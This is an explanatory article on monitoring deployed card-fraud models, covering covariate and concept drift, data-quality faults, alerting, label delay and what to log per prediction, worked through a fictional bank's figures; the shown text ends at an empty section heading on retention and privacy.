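# Monitoring deployed machine-learning models for drift and data faults, and alerting the people responsible

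## How a deployed fraud model works and what can go wrong with it

Model monitoring means watching a machine-learning model after an organisation has put it to work, so that someone notices when it starts to fail, finds out why and does something about it. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its rules from past examples instead of from a programmer. Engineers train the model by fitting it to old data, then deploy it by connecting it to live data and letting its output affect real decisions. Ordinary software often fails with a crash or an error message, but a model that receives broken or unfamiliar data usually returns a less accurate number without any warning.

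Card fraud is a good case to study because the losses, mistakes and staff hours are all easy to count. Fraud detection is also a common use of AI at large banks. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, put the share of large supervised banks that use AI "in some form" at more than 85%, but that figure covers every use, from chatbots to coding. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that ten of the participating banks used AI for fraud detection, and that they made up about 26% of the large banks reporting such systems in production, which implies roughly 38 banks. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of large banks in the 2024 supervisory data as 110. If both documents rely on the same returns, about a third of large banks use AI for fraud detection,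 allowing for rounding.

### From purchase to dispute

Suppose someone pays €420 for a camera in an online shop at two in the morning. The bank that issued the card receives a message with the amount, the time, the merchant and the card number. Its software turns the message into *features*, the numbers that a model takes as input. Some come straight from the message, such as the amount and the hour. Others depend on the card's history, such as how far the amount exceeds the usual purchase, how many payments were made with the card in the past hour, and whether it has been used with this merchant before. The software gets these from other databases, any of which can fail.

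The model combines the features into a *score*, a single number that is higher for more suspicious payments. If engineers have calibrated the score, it can be read as the probability of fraud, so about 40% of payments scored 0.4 are fraudulent. The bank chooses a *threshold*, and any payment that scores above it becomes a *flagged transaction*. The camera payment scores above the threshold, so the bank holds it, and a *reviewer*, an analyst who decides whether flagged transactions are fraud, opens the case.

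In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) draw on their experience at the travel site Booking.com to describe how anti-fraud departments at online businesses work. The decision system they describe combines the model's score with rules that investigators write by hand. It can let a request through, ask for extra verification, block it or send it to an investigator. This matters for monitoring because a sudden rise in blocked payments may come from an edit to a rule, with no change to the model.

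The reviewer sees that the delivery address for the camera resembles an older one on the account, judges the purchase genuine and releases the money. Six weeks later the cardholder sees the purchase on a statement, does not recognise it and disputes it, and the bank confirms the fraud. That confirmed answer, fraud or genuine, is the transaction's *label*, and the six weeks are its *label delay*. Until then, the reviewer's mistaken verdict had served as a provisional label. Tax and colleagues explain that labels generally come from investigators and from outside notices, such as a card issuer's report of fraud. They add that when a system blocks a payment automatically, no dispute can follow, so the bank may never learn whether the block was right.

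### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

Most fraud models are one of two kinds. The first, a *classifier*, learns from past transactions that already have labels. A popular technique is gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. The ECB names it as typical of the well-established methods that banks at its workshops used, and none of those banks used generative AI to detect fraud. However, the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, reports that 55% of the banks it surveyed use general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, and it lists detecting and notifying fraudulent activity among the most common uses (EBA, 2025). The samples and questions differ, so both findings can be true.

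An *anomaly detector* needs no labels. It holds a description of normal behaviour and scores each payment by its distance from that. With a single feature, the distance can be as simple as

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the amount of this payment, μ is the card's average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely its purchases usually spread. If a card's purchases average €40 with a standard deviation of €15, a payment of €400 lies (400 − 40) / 15 = 24 standard deviations out. Practical detectors measure distance across many features together, but the idea is the same.

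A detector can catch a new kind of fraud the first day anyone tries it, which a classifier often can't because it has no past examples of it. But a detector also raises false alarms on honest but unusual spending, such as that of a couple on honeymoon in another hemisphere, and it can miss the many thieves who take care to spend like everybody else. A classifier becomes less accurate when fraud comes to look different from the labelled frauds in its training data, and a detector does when normal behaviour moves away from its stored description. A detector's score is a distance, so it can't be read as a probability without further work. The bank in the example below uses a classifier.

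None of the banks in the ECB's workshops let their models keep learning after deployment. Singh and colleagues explain that this keeps the models stable and auditable. It also means that a model can't adapt to changes in how customers and thieves behave until a person retrains it.

### The example and its figures

The example bank and its numbers are fictional, and the numbers stay fixed from here on. The bank handles 1,000,000 card transactions a day, of which 2,000 are fraud. The model flags 2,500 transactions a day, and 1,000 of these are fraud. The bank holds each flagged transaction until a reviewer has checked it. It employs 25 reviewers, who each check 100 transactions a day, so the flagged transactions exactly fill their time.

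| | Fraud | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and held | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Let through | 1,000 | 996,500 | 997,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged transactions that are fraud, here 1,000 / 2,500 = 40%. *Recall* is the share of all frauds that the model flags, here 1,000 / 2,000 = 50%. At 40% precision, 1,500 honest customers a day have a payment held, but fraud is 200 times more common among flagged transactions than among all transactions, where the rate is 0.2%. Lowering the threshold would catch more fraud but would normally reduce precision, and the bank would have nobody to check the extra cases.

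Accuracy, the share of all transactions that a model sorts correctly, is nearly useless here, though most people would choose it first. The bank's model is right about 1,000 frauds and 996,500 genuine payments, which gives an accuracy of 99.75%. A program that flags nothing would be right about all 998,000 genuine payments and wrong about all 2,000 frauds, so it would have a higher accuracy, 99.8%, while stopping no fraud. If the bank's model failed overnight and let everything through, a dashboard of accuracy would show a small improvement.

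The bank can't complete the whole table on the same day. By evening the reviewers have given 2,500 verdicts, enough to estimate precision. Recall also depends on the frauds the model missed, and the bank learns of most of those only when customers dispute the transactions.

### Drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the data a deployed model meets, or in how those data relate to the right answer. A little notation keeps its forms apart. Let X stand for a transaction's features and Y for its label. P(X) is then the mix of transactions, P(Y|X) is the chance that a transaction with given features is fraud, and P(Y) is the overall fraud rate, 0.2% at the bank. The three are tied together, because the overall rate is the average of the rates for each sort of transaction, weighted by how common each sort is:

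P(Y) = Σ P(Y|x) P(x)

For example, suppose X is a single feature, whether the payment was online or in a shop. Of the bank's daily payments, 200,000 are online, with a fraud rate of 0.6%, and 800,000 are in shops, with a rate of 0.1%. That makes 1,200 frauds online and 800 in shops, for a total of 2,000, as before.

*Covariate drift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose customers start shopping online more, so that online payments double to 400,000 and shop payments fall to 600,000. The fraud rate for each type of payment is unchanged, so what the model learned about each type is still true, but total frauds rise to 3,000 (2,400 online and 600 in shops). The bank may still have trouble, because more payments will probably cross the threshold than 25 people can check. Some of the new online purchases may also be of a kind so rare in the training data that the model's scores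 for them are based on very little evidence.

*Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input has a different chance of being fraud. Thieves find a way to use stolen cards at shop terminals, and the fraud rate in shops doubles to 0.2%. The mix of payments stays the same, and frauds rise to 1,200 + 1,600 = 2,800. The model still gives shop payments their old, low scores. In this pure form of concept drift, the inputs have not changed, so monitoring them would not reveal it. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on monitoring, likewise says that a shift in features may well be harmless, whereas concept drift usually damages performance and is hard to detect.

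The fraud rate, P(Y), rose as a by-product in both of those examples, but it can also be where the change begins. Suppose a gang doubles its activity without changing its methods, so that the bank has 4,000 frauds a day that look just like the old 2,000. The model still catches half, now 2,000, and still flags about 1,500 genuine payments. Precision rises to 2,000 / 3,500, or 57%, even though missed frauds have doubled to 2,000 a day and the reviewers have 1,000 more cases than they can handle. The odds of fraud also roughly double for every payment, flagged or not, so a score of 0.4 (odds of 2 to 3) should now be 0.57 (odds of 4 to 3). Strictly, this means P(Y|X) has changed too, and the case could be classed as concept drift. A separate name is still useful because engineers may only need to rescale the scores, whereas a new kind of fraud would call for a new model.

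### Data faults that look like drift

A *data-quality failure* is a fault in collecting, transforming or delivering data that makes the model's input misstate what happened. Suppose that after a software update some shop terminals stop filling in the field that marks a payment as made in person, and the bank's pipeline (the chain of programs that carries data to the model) fills every blank with "online". The model then receives 200,000 shop payments a day labelled as online. The recorded online share jumps from 20% to 40%, just as it did in the covariate drift example above, but customers haven't changed their habits, so P(X) for the real payments is the same as before.

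The two cases call for nearly opposite responses. If customers really have moved online, recent data describe the world better than old data do, and the bank may want to retrain on them. If the field is broken, the recent data are faulty, and the bank should repair the pipeline or return to an earlier version of it (*rollback*). Retraining would make matters worse. The 400,000 payments marked "online" contain the 1,200 real online frauds plus about 200 from shops, a rate of 0.35%, so a model trained on those records would treat online payments as little more than half as risky as they are, even after someone repaired the field. Conversely, an engineer who mistakes a real surge in online shopping for a bug and "corrects" the records back to the old mix creates a data fault.

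Writers differ on where to draw the line between drift and data faults. Leest and colleagues count both as drift, calling it natural when it comes from people and markets and unnatural when it comes from faults in the data. In their example, a website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and an alert goes off when visits from younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign may have brought in a crowd of older shoppers for a week, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed what younger users do, in which case the model needs retraining. Or somebody could have changed the data format without telling anyone, in which case the pipeline needs repair. The engineer can't tell which from the statistic alone and has to check other sources, such as error logs or the marketing calendar.

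Banks may not be ready for this. In the ECB workshops, few banks had automated validation tools or explicit fallback procedures for a failing AI system, and only a few reported applying data-management standards effectively. The sample was 13 banks describing their own practices, so the sector as a whole could be better or worse prepared.

### Case alerts and model alerts

A system like this produces two kinds of alert. A *case alert* concerns one flagged transaction and goes to a reviewer, who decides whether it is fraud. The bank produces 2,500 of these on an ordinary day, and most are false alarms even when the model is working properly. A *model alert* is a message that the model or its data may be failing. It goes to the *model owner*, the person or team responsible for the model's behaviour in use, and should be rare. Bank supervisors care about what happens after a model alert. Machado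 asks that banks be able to detect drift and have "clear escalation and remediation processes" for models that behave unexpectedly.

The reviewers' verdicts on case alerts are some of the best early evidence for a model alert, but no single reviewer sees enough cases to notice a problem reliably. If precision falls from 40% to 32% one day, a reviewer with 100 cases finds about 32 frauds instead of the expected 40. If cases are independent, the standard deviation of that count is √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 5, so the shortfall could easily be chance. Together, the bank's 25 reviewers would expect to find 1,000 frauds among 2,500 cases, with a standard deviation of about 24. They find about 800, which is eight standard deviations short and far too large a gap to be chance if cases are independent. In practice the normal spread is wider because frauds arrive in clusters, and Tax and colleagues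 note that many cases can belong to one attack. A gap that size would still deserve investigation. It might come from drift, from a broken feature that makes honest payments look suspicious, or from new instructions to the reviewers about what to count as fraud.

Verdicts are also limited to flagged transactions, so the bank can use them to measure precision but learns almost nothing from them about the 1,000 frauds a day that the model misses. The bank could have reviewers check some unflagged transactions, but only about one in a thousand of those is fraud. A reviewer who spent each day checking 100 of them, chosen at random, would find a fraud roughly one day in ten.

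## How payments, customers and fraudsters change after training

After a year in use, a fraud model may be processing payments quite different from those it was trained on. Fraudsters change their methods to get past the bank's defences, customers change their habits for reasons unconnected with fraud, and the bank launches products and alters its checks. Tax and colleagues call drift *adversarial* when fraudsters cause it by trying to beat the detection system, and *natural* when it has another cause. Natural drift often affects a large share of all payments, whereas adversarial drift can be confined to the 0.2% that are fraudulent.

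### Thieves who test the defences

Tax and colleagues point out that fraudsters control a payment's features only indirectly. A thief can choose the amount, the merchant and the hour, but can't change the card's history. So thieves experiment, for example by trying payments of different sizes with a batch of stolen card numbers and making more of those that go through. The resulting drift is usually gradual, because successful attacks slowly become more common and blocked ones rarer. Fraudsters also retry old methods now and then to see whether they are still blocked, so an attack that disappeared two years ago can return.

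The experiments may leave a visible trace, such as a run of small payments on many cards at one merchant. The changes that follow are harder to interpret. Suppose the thieves behind 500 of the 1,000 frauds that the example bank catches each day learn that it holds payments above €300, and start keeping their payments below that amount. The model now flags 2,000 payments a day, of which 500 are fraud, so precision falls from 40% to 25%. The reviewers would see the same numbers if those thieves had given up. But if the thieves have adapted, the bank is missing 1,500 frauds a day instead of the 1,000 it already missed. It may have to wait weeks for customers' disputes to find out which has happened.

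Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, tracked movements like this in online purchases from Microsoft's business partners. To see which products fraudsters were targeting, they calculated

weight of evidence = ln(product's share of frauds / product's share of genuine purchases)

A product that accounts for 6% of frauds and 2% of genuine purchases scores ln(6/2), or about 1.1. A score of zero means fraudsters have no special interest in the product. In one comparison of ten products, fraudsters concentrated on one product on 1 March and on a different one by 15 April.

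Mao and colleagues then added these measures and recent fraud rates to a gradient-boosting model as features, which they updated daily. With 0.5% of genuine purchases wrongly flagged, this model caught 2.2% more fraud than a static one at one partner and 12.3% more at another, in relative terms. The attacks they show date from 2016 and 2017, so the size of the gain may not apply today. They also split the purchases at random into training and test sets, so both sets cover the same period and the comparison can't show how fast a static model decays. Their evidence for decay is a graph for one business, where a static model does much worse on purchases from outside its training period. They give no figures for the drop and don't say how far apart the periods were.

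Computer security has a similar problem. Some malware generates long lists of internet domain names that it can use to contact its controllers, and researchers train classifiers to recognise those names. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on 2017 data missed a substantial portion of the names that later malware produced. Those trained on 2023 data did well at first but deteriorated rapidly within a year or two, so retraining helped only briefly. Card thieves probably have less freedom to adapt than malware writers, because many of a payment's features depend on the cardholder.

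A bank that watches only averages over all payments could miss a large change in fraud. If half of the example bank's 1,200 daily online frauds moved to shops, the online share of payments would only fall from 20% to 19.94%. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) measures this masking effect on simulated card data, using SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among the features that produced it. The features' contributions changed over three times as much among frauds as across all transactions. This was an exploratory test of a single model, but the same arithmetic applies to any bank where fraud is rare.

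### Customers and the calendar

Honest customers change their behaviour every week. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, measured this in payments that Belgian cardholders made in person between March and May 2015. For each pair of the 92 days, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day to tell which day a payment came from, then tested it on 5,000 more from each. The more the classifier improved on guessing, the more the mix of payments had shifted between the two days.

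The days fell into four groups that closely matched the calendar: ordinary working days; Saturdays and most Fridays; Sundays and public holidays; and weekdays in the school holidays. A monitor would therefore do better to compare Sundays with other Sundays, because comparing each Sunday with the Saturday before it would make it report drift every week.

However, adding the type of day as a feature did little to improve fraud detection. In tests by Lucas and colleagues, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, rose from 0.199 to 0.204 on average, but fell in two of the five test weeks. They warn that this gain might vanish in a model with richer features. The data are over ten years old, leave out online shopping and cover only three months, which is too short to show a yearly cycle.

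A shock such as the 2020 lockdowns is much larger and doesn't follow the calendar. When shops close, the mix of merchants, the usual amounts and the online share can all move within days, so a monitor of inputs easily detects the change. The effect on fraud risk is harder to determine. Suppose that before a lockdown 1,000 of the bank's customers a day place their first online grocery order, and 20 of those orders are fraud, a rate of 2%. The lockdown then adds 20,000 first orders a day, all from honest customers. The thieves haven't changed their behavior, but the fraud rate for such orders drops to 20 in 21,000, or about 0.1%. Natural drift has changed P(Y|X) as well as P(X), and a model that learned the old rate will now overestimate the fraud risk of these orders.

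### Changes the bank makes itself

New products, new markets and redesigned payment pages also change the data. If the bank starts issuing cards in another country, the data will include merchants and spending habits that the model wasn't trained on. Tax and colleagues note that changes to a platform usually cause sudden drift, because they take effect when engineers release the new code. Staff can trace this drift fairly easily by comparing the time of the jump with the release log. However, many firms try a change on a fraction of users first, which makes the first jump smaller. A new payment page that 5% of customers see will move the overall figures by only about a twentieth of its full effect.

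Another model can cause drift too. Tax and colleagues give the example of a webshop with one fraud model at login and another at payment. An update to the login model changes which fraudsters get as far as paying, so the payment model scores a different population. The same could happen at the example bank if it added a check that stops thieves from loading stolen cards into a phone wallet. Suppose the check doesn't affect honest customers and prevents 800 frauds a day, of which the card model would have caught 600 and missed 200.

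| | Before the new check | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds the new check stops | 0 | 800 |
| Frauds that reach the model | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Frauds the model catches | 1,000 | 400 |
| Frauds that succeed | 1,000 | 800 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Model's precision | 40% | 21% |
| Model's recall | 50% | 33% |

The bank is better protected than before, even though both of the model's main measures have fallen sharply. Someone who saw only those two numbers would think the model was failing. The bank may still want to retrain the model or raise the threshold, because reviewers now spend four-fifths of their time on honest customers.

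The fraud model also changes its own future data by blocking payments. Mao and colleagues observe that when a merchant adopts a new defence, fraudsters may quickly find another weakness or turn their attention elsewhere. If they turn to a different bank, fraud at this one falls, and it may rise again when the other bank improves its defences. A model that works well can therefore make its training data out of date sooner than a poor one would. (Blocking also distorts the labels, a problem that comes up again with the measurement of performance.)

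### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) sorts drift by its pattern over time. In *sudden* drift, a new state replaces the old one at a single moment. In *gradual* drift, the two coexist while the new one becomes more common, as when more and more thieves take up the same trick. In *incremental* drift, which many writers also call gradual, the change happens in steps so small that they show only over a long period. In *recurring* drift, an earlier state comes back.

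Sources differ on whether seasonal changes count as drift. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, uses the yearly rise in fraud around Black Friday as an example of recurring drift. Žliobaitė counts seasonal changes only if their timing is uncertain, as with the summer peak in ice-cream sales, which depends on the weather. Her rule suits monitoring well, because the bank knows the date of Black Friday in advance and can compare it with the previous one. It needs an alert only if this year's is unusual.

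Sudden change is the easiest to detect, provided that it affects something the bank measures. If the example bank's precision fell from 40% to 25% overnight, nobody could mistake the drop for chance. If precision instead fell by 0.2 points a day, well within its normal daily variation, the same drop would take 75 days. To detect it, the bank would have to compare today's precision with that of a much earlier period.

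*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports a simulation in which a standard detector called ADWIN, tuned on sudden drift, failed to detect gradual drift. ADWIN looks for a difference between a model's recent and earlier error rates. In the simulation, it received the correct answer immediately after every prediction, which isn't possible at a bank whose labels arrive six weeks late.

Recurring change is easy to see but easy to misread, especially if the training data cover only part of the cycle. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained the same neural network to predict the weather, first on a full year of data and then on three months. The version trained on three months made errors that rose and fell more regularly and reached higher peaks. A fraud model trained only on spring and summer payments could go wrong every December for the same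 reason.

### Why anomaly detectors and classifiers fail differently

When the 20,000 customers start buying groceries online, an anomaly detector may flag every one of their orders as unusual. That would give the example bank's 25 reviewers eight days of work in a single day, nearly all of it on honest people. Tax and colleagues expect a similar spike of false alarms with every release of a change to an e-commerce platform.

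In a classifier built from decision trees, each tree instead applies a series of tests to a payment, such as whether the amount is above €100, and scores it based on the past payments with the same results. If a €60 grocery order matches thousands of past payments that were nearly all honest, it gets a low score, and most of the new customers pass. But if thieves begin to test stolen cards with €60 grocery orders, those orders get the same low score until enough of them have labels and someone retrains the model. An anomaly detector might catch these frauds if something else about them is unusual. Even so, Tax and colleagues report that classifiers often do better in industry, particularly on frauds that continue an attack already under way when engineers trained the model.

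*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) is a rare test of a classifier and an anomaly detector on the same payments, the public IEEE-CIS dataset. Ozechi trained on the earliest 60% of transactions and divided the rest into four later periods of 59,054 each. Between 54% and 70% of the features had shifted in each period, but he found no statistically detectable change in P(Y|X), the probability of fraud given those features. The classifier, a random forest that combines many decision trees, showed no significant loss of performance. The anomaly detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last.

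This fits the idea that input drift hurts detectors more than classifiers, but Ozechi scored the two with different measures. Ozechi judged the classifier by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random fraud scores higher than a random genuine payment, which doesn't depend on how common fraud is. The detector's measure, F1, does depend on it, and the fraud rate fell from 4.32% to 3.13% before recovering to 3.75%. The changing fraud rate can't be the whole explanation, because the detector's results kept getting worse while the rate recovered. Ozechi also trained new detectors on each of the later periods, and these declined in the same way. If the only problem had been an outdated description of normal behaviour, the newer detectors should have avoided it. Later frauds may have stood out less from genuine payments.

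Dasari, who studied the same data for a different purpose, also found that 190 of 428 features had shifted between the earlier and later halves, but the model's performance didn't fall consistently. With data like these, a bank that retrained its classifier every time the inputs shifted would often do so unnecessarily.

### What the 91% figure counts

Vela and colleagues tested four standard types of model on 32 data sets and saw performance degrade over time in 91% of the 128 pairs of model type and data set. People who write about monitoring often quote this as a finding that 91% of machine-learning models get worse with age. The models in the study predicted the next day's weather in Basel, patients' waiting times at a hospital, flight delays at 15 American airports and the closing prices of 11 shares. None of the data was about fraud, and every model predicted a quantity instead of sorting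 cases into classes.

For each pair, the researchers simulated many deployments. They trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, tested it on data from some time later, and divided its later error by its error at the start. They chose data without abrupt changes, so the 91% figure covers only gradual ageing. They don't give a cut-off for "degradation" with that figure, so it doesn't show how much worse the models became. Some models' performance hardly changed for years. On the weather data, a neural network performed well for about a year and then started to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

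The study is decent evidence that a model can decay without any obvious change in its data, and that decay depends partly on the type of model. It does not estimate how likely a bank's fraud classifier is to decay, or how soon.

### AI-assisted fraud

Criminals now use AI to write convincing messages, imitate voices and invent identities. If this lets them try more variations at lower cost, adversarial drift should speed up. Andries Maritz of Entersekt, which sells authentication systems to banks, says this is already happening. In Bizcommunity's *How AI in fraud is turning banks' own defenses against them*, he describes attacks that probe a bank's controls and adjust in real time to which payments it flags. He sees few new kinds of fraud, but says existing kinds are becoming more adaptable. His account is informed, but he gives no counts and has a commercial interest in the threat. The same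 article cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI could bring fraud losses in the United States to $40 billion by 2027.

Some figures show fraud attempts rising. *The Next Fraud Frontier Is the Impostor Who Passes Every Check* (PYMNTS, 2026), a piece produced with a payments company, cites data from UK Finance, a banking trade body. Scam attempts rose by 62% and phishing attempts by 140% across more than 100 million accounts at nine institutions. The data don't separate criminals who used AI from those who didn't. They also don't show how many attempts ended in a card payment, and a card-fraud model would see only those that did.

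The type of fraud matters as well as the amount. If a thief uses a cloned voice to take over an account, the payments that follow may still be unusual for that customer. But if the thief persuades the customer to pay, the customer makes the payment on their usual device, and both kinds of model have fewer signs of fraud to detect.

### Purchases by AI agents

An AI shopping agent is a program that chooses goods and pays for them on a customer's behalf. Card networks have prepared for such purchases faster than evidence of actual use has grown. In December 2025 Visa announced that its partners had completed "hundreds" of controlled purchases by agents, and it predicted that "millions" of consumers would use agents to buy things by the 2026 holiday season, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. By late October 2026 Visa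 had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). The number of partners is a poor guide to the number of payments, and neither it nor the number of controlled purchases shows what share of card traffic comes from agents. A few hundred purchases would be too few to notice in a single day's data at the example bank.

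If agents become common, their honest purchases may look a lot like fraud. An agent can buy from several shops within seconds at three in the morning, and it may use an automated browser, as some of Visa's pilots did. An anomaly detector would probably flag many of these purchases. A classifier could make the same mistake if most of the automated payments in its training data were fraudulent. The networks also replace the card number with a *token*, a substitute credential that can limit what an agent may buy. Unless the bank's pipeline links the token to the original card, the customer's history will appear blank, and this data fault will coincide with the real change in behaviour.

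Visa has developed a protocol that uses cryptographic signatures to tell approved agents from malicious bots, and Mastercard finished enabling its own agent payments for all US card issuers in November 2025, according to Money.bg's *Visa и Mastercard изграждат платежна инфраструктура*. If the signature or some other marker reaches the bank, the bank can monitor agent purchases as a separate group, but a model trained before such purchases existed won't have learned how to use the marker.

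The same article raises the question of who is responsible when an agent buys the wrong product or books a hotel for the wrong date. A customer may well dispute such a purchase even though nobody stole anything. If the bank records those disputes as fraud, its labels will change meaning, and the next model trained on them will learn to treat agents' mistakes as theft.

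## What to record about each prediction

A bank can tell complaints about a shopping agent's mistakes from real thefts only if it has recorded why each customer disputed a payment. Most other questions about a deployed model also depend on what the organisation saved at the time. The example bank writes a *log record* for every payment the model scores and adds to it as people act on the payment. Here is the record for the €420 camera that a reviewer released and the cardholder disputed six weeks later.

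| Field | Camera purchase | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | T-7F31C9 | Which score, verdict and label belong to the same payment? |
| Event time | 3 March 2026, 01:04:11 UTC | When did the customer or thief act? |
| Scoring time | 3 March 2026, 01:04:12 UTC | Was the score late, and what data existed by then? |
| Feature values | €420; local hour 2; online; 5.25 times the card's average; 0 payments in past hour; new merchant | What did the model receive? |
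| Missing-value markers | Payments in past hour: database timed out, 0 filled in | Which values are real and which are stand-ins? |
| Model version | M14 | Which model produced the score? |
| Feature-code version | F62 | Did the bank change how it calculates a feature? |
| Threshold version | H9 (flag above 0.25) | Would the same score have led to the same action last month? |
| Score | 0.46 | Have scores shifted, and are they still calibrated? |
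| Action taken | Held for review | What did the bank do with the payment? |
| Reviewer and verdict | R17: genuine, 3 March 2026, 09:40 UTC | How often are reviewers wrong? |
| Label | Fraud | Was the model right? |
| Label source | Cardholder's dispute, upheld by the bank | How far can the bank trust the label? |
| Label arrival time | 14 April 2026, 10:15 UTC | When did the bank find out? |

The two times at the top are a second apart here, but some terminals, such as those on planes, store payments and send them hours later. If the bank grouped payments by scoring time, some of Saturday's purchases would count as Sunday's. The log uses UTC because local clocks repeat an hour every autumn. The feature uses the buyer's local hour, which is why one shows 1 a.m. and the other 2 a.m.

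The action needs its own field because the bank's hand-written rules can block payments too. If one of them had blocked the camera purchase, the record would need to include that rule's name.

### Features as the model received them

When the thief bought the camera, the bank's software queried a database for the number of payments the card had made in the past hour. The database was slow, so the software gave the model 0 when the true number was, say, three. An engineer who recalculates the feature a month later will get 3, see it next to a score of 0.46, and perhaps wrongly conclude that the model gives too little weight to bursts of spending, when the problem is the slow database.

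Recalculation can give the wrong value even when every database works. Before the camera purchase, the card had 20 purchases averaging €80, so the model received 420 / 80 = 5.25. If the engineer's query includes the camera itself, the average becomes (20 × 80 + 420) / 21, or about €96, and the ratio falls to 4.4. A model trained on such values would learn from data that no live model will ever have. Engineers call a mismatch between training data and live data *training–serving skew*. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists it among the things to monitor before data reach the model.

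The marker matters because 0 is also an ordinary value. If timeouts rose from 0.1% to 10% of payments, the feature would shift towards 0 and customers would seem to be shopping less often. With the marker, a simple check on the incoming data can count the timeouts.

### Labels that arrive late or change

When the camera's fraud label arrives, the bank should store it beside the reviewer's verdict and record the source of each. Overwriting the verdict would erase the evidence that reviewer R17 made a mistake. A blank label must mean "not known yet", because a program that treats blanks as "genuine" will count nearly all of last week's missed frauds as honest payments.

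The arrival time lets the bank reconstruct what it knew on a given day. Suppose that in June the model owner designs a new alert and tests whether it would have caught a problem in early March. By then the log contains nearly all of March's labels. Without arrival times, the test would use the camera's fraud label on 3 March, six weeks before the bank had it, and the alert would seem to catch the problem much sooner than it could have.

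### Payments the model let through

A log of only the 2,500 flagged payments would be 400 times smaller than a full one, but it would leave out half of the fraud. Once the thieves learned to keep their payments below €300, their 500 frauds a day would no longer appear in it. When the disputes arrived weeks later, the bank could look up the payments in its accounts, but it would have no scores or feature values for them. It couldn't tell whether the frauds had scored just under the threshold or close to zero. If they were just under, lowering the threshold might catch them, but if they were close to zero, the bank probably needs a new model.

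The bank also can't use flagged payments to judge whether ordinary shopping has changed, because they make up 0.25% of all payments and the model selects them for looking unusual.

### A question that needs the feature-code version

Suppose the number of flagged payments jumps from 2,500 to 3,000 one Tuesday. According to the release log, engineers installed new feature code that morning on half of the bank's servers, which each receive a random share of payments. The model owner wants to know whether the new code or a change in customers caused the jump.

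If every record includes the feature-code version, she can split the day's payments in two:

| | Payments | Flagged if the code is the cause | Flagged if customers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old feature code | 500,000 | 1,250 | 1,500 |
| New feature code | 500,000 | 1,750 | 1,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Both halves contain the same mix of customers, so the code is the likely cause of a gap of 500. If payments are independent, chance would typically produce a gap of about √3,000, or 55. Without the version field, she sees only the bottom row, which is identical in both cases. The release log doesn't help because it gives the time of the change but not which code handled each payment. She could return all the servers to the old code and watch what happens, but that would take another day and wouldn't explain Tuesday if the mix of customers had changed again by then.

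### Full logs, samples and running totals

If a record takes 2 kilobytes, the bank's million payments produce 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Saving storage is therefore a weak reason for this bank to record only a sample of its predictions, though it is a better reason for a company that scores video or has a thousand times the traffic.

When an organisation records only a sample of predictions, its estimates about rare cases become the least reliable. A random 1% of the bank's payments would include about 20 frauds a day. Keeping every flagged payment and 1% of the rest is better, but still captures only about 10 of the 1,000 missed frauds. Multiplying the number of missed frauds in the sample by 100 gives the right total on average, but with a standard deviation of about 315. If the true recall is 50%, the estimate for a single day could easily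 be anywhere from 43% to 59%.

The bank doesn't know which records it will need until the labels arrive, so it does better to wait before deleting any. It could keep everything for 90 days, then keep only the flagged payments (2,500 a day), the missed frauds (1,000) and a random 1% of the remaining 996,500. That leaves about 13,500 records a day, or 1.3% of the total, and includes every fraud that customers report within the 90 days. If a customer first disputes an unflagged payment on day 100, the bank has only a 1 in 100 chance of still having the record.

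Each record the bank keeps also needs a field for the probability with which it was kept. An honest payment kept with a probability of 1% represents 100 payments, while a fraud represents one. Without these probabilities, an analyst would calculate a fraud rate of 15% from the thinned log, when the real rate is 0.2%.

Running totals take less storage than raw records. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon's monitoring service uses them. To track an average, each server keeps a count and a sum, and the service adds them together. If one server has handled 600 payments worth €30,000 and another 400 worth €28,000, the overall average is €58,000 / 1,000 = €58. Averaging the two servers' own averages, €50 and €70, would give the wrong answer, €60. The service can save one count and one sum per hour and later combine them to get the average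 over any run of hours.

A median is harder to compute exactly because that requires storing every value. Nigenda and colleagues use a *sketch*, a compact summary that gives an approximate answer. To get a result between the 49th and 51st percentiles, a random sample needs on the order of 10,000 values, while a sketch needs only about 100.

But a team can only break down a total in ways it planned for. The bank can't use the hourly average amount to work out the average for shop payments alone, and it can't attach a label that arrives in April to a sum it calculated in March. Nigenda and colleagues keep a sample of raw records alongside the summaries, partly to calculate measures that no sketch covers. The bank could reasonably keep raw records for months and hourly totals for years, so that it can compare one Black Friday with another.

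### Retention and privacy

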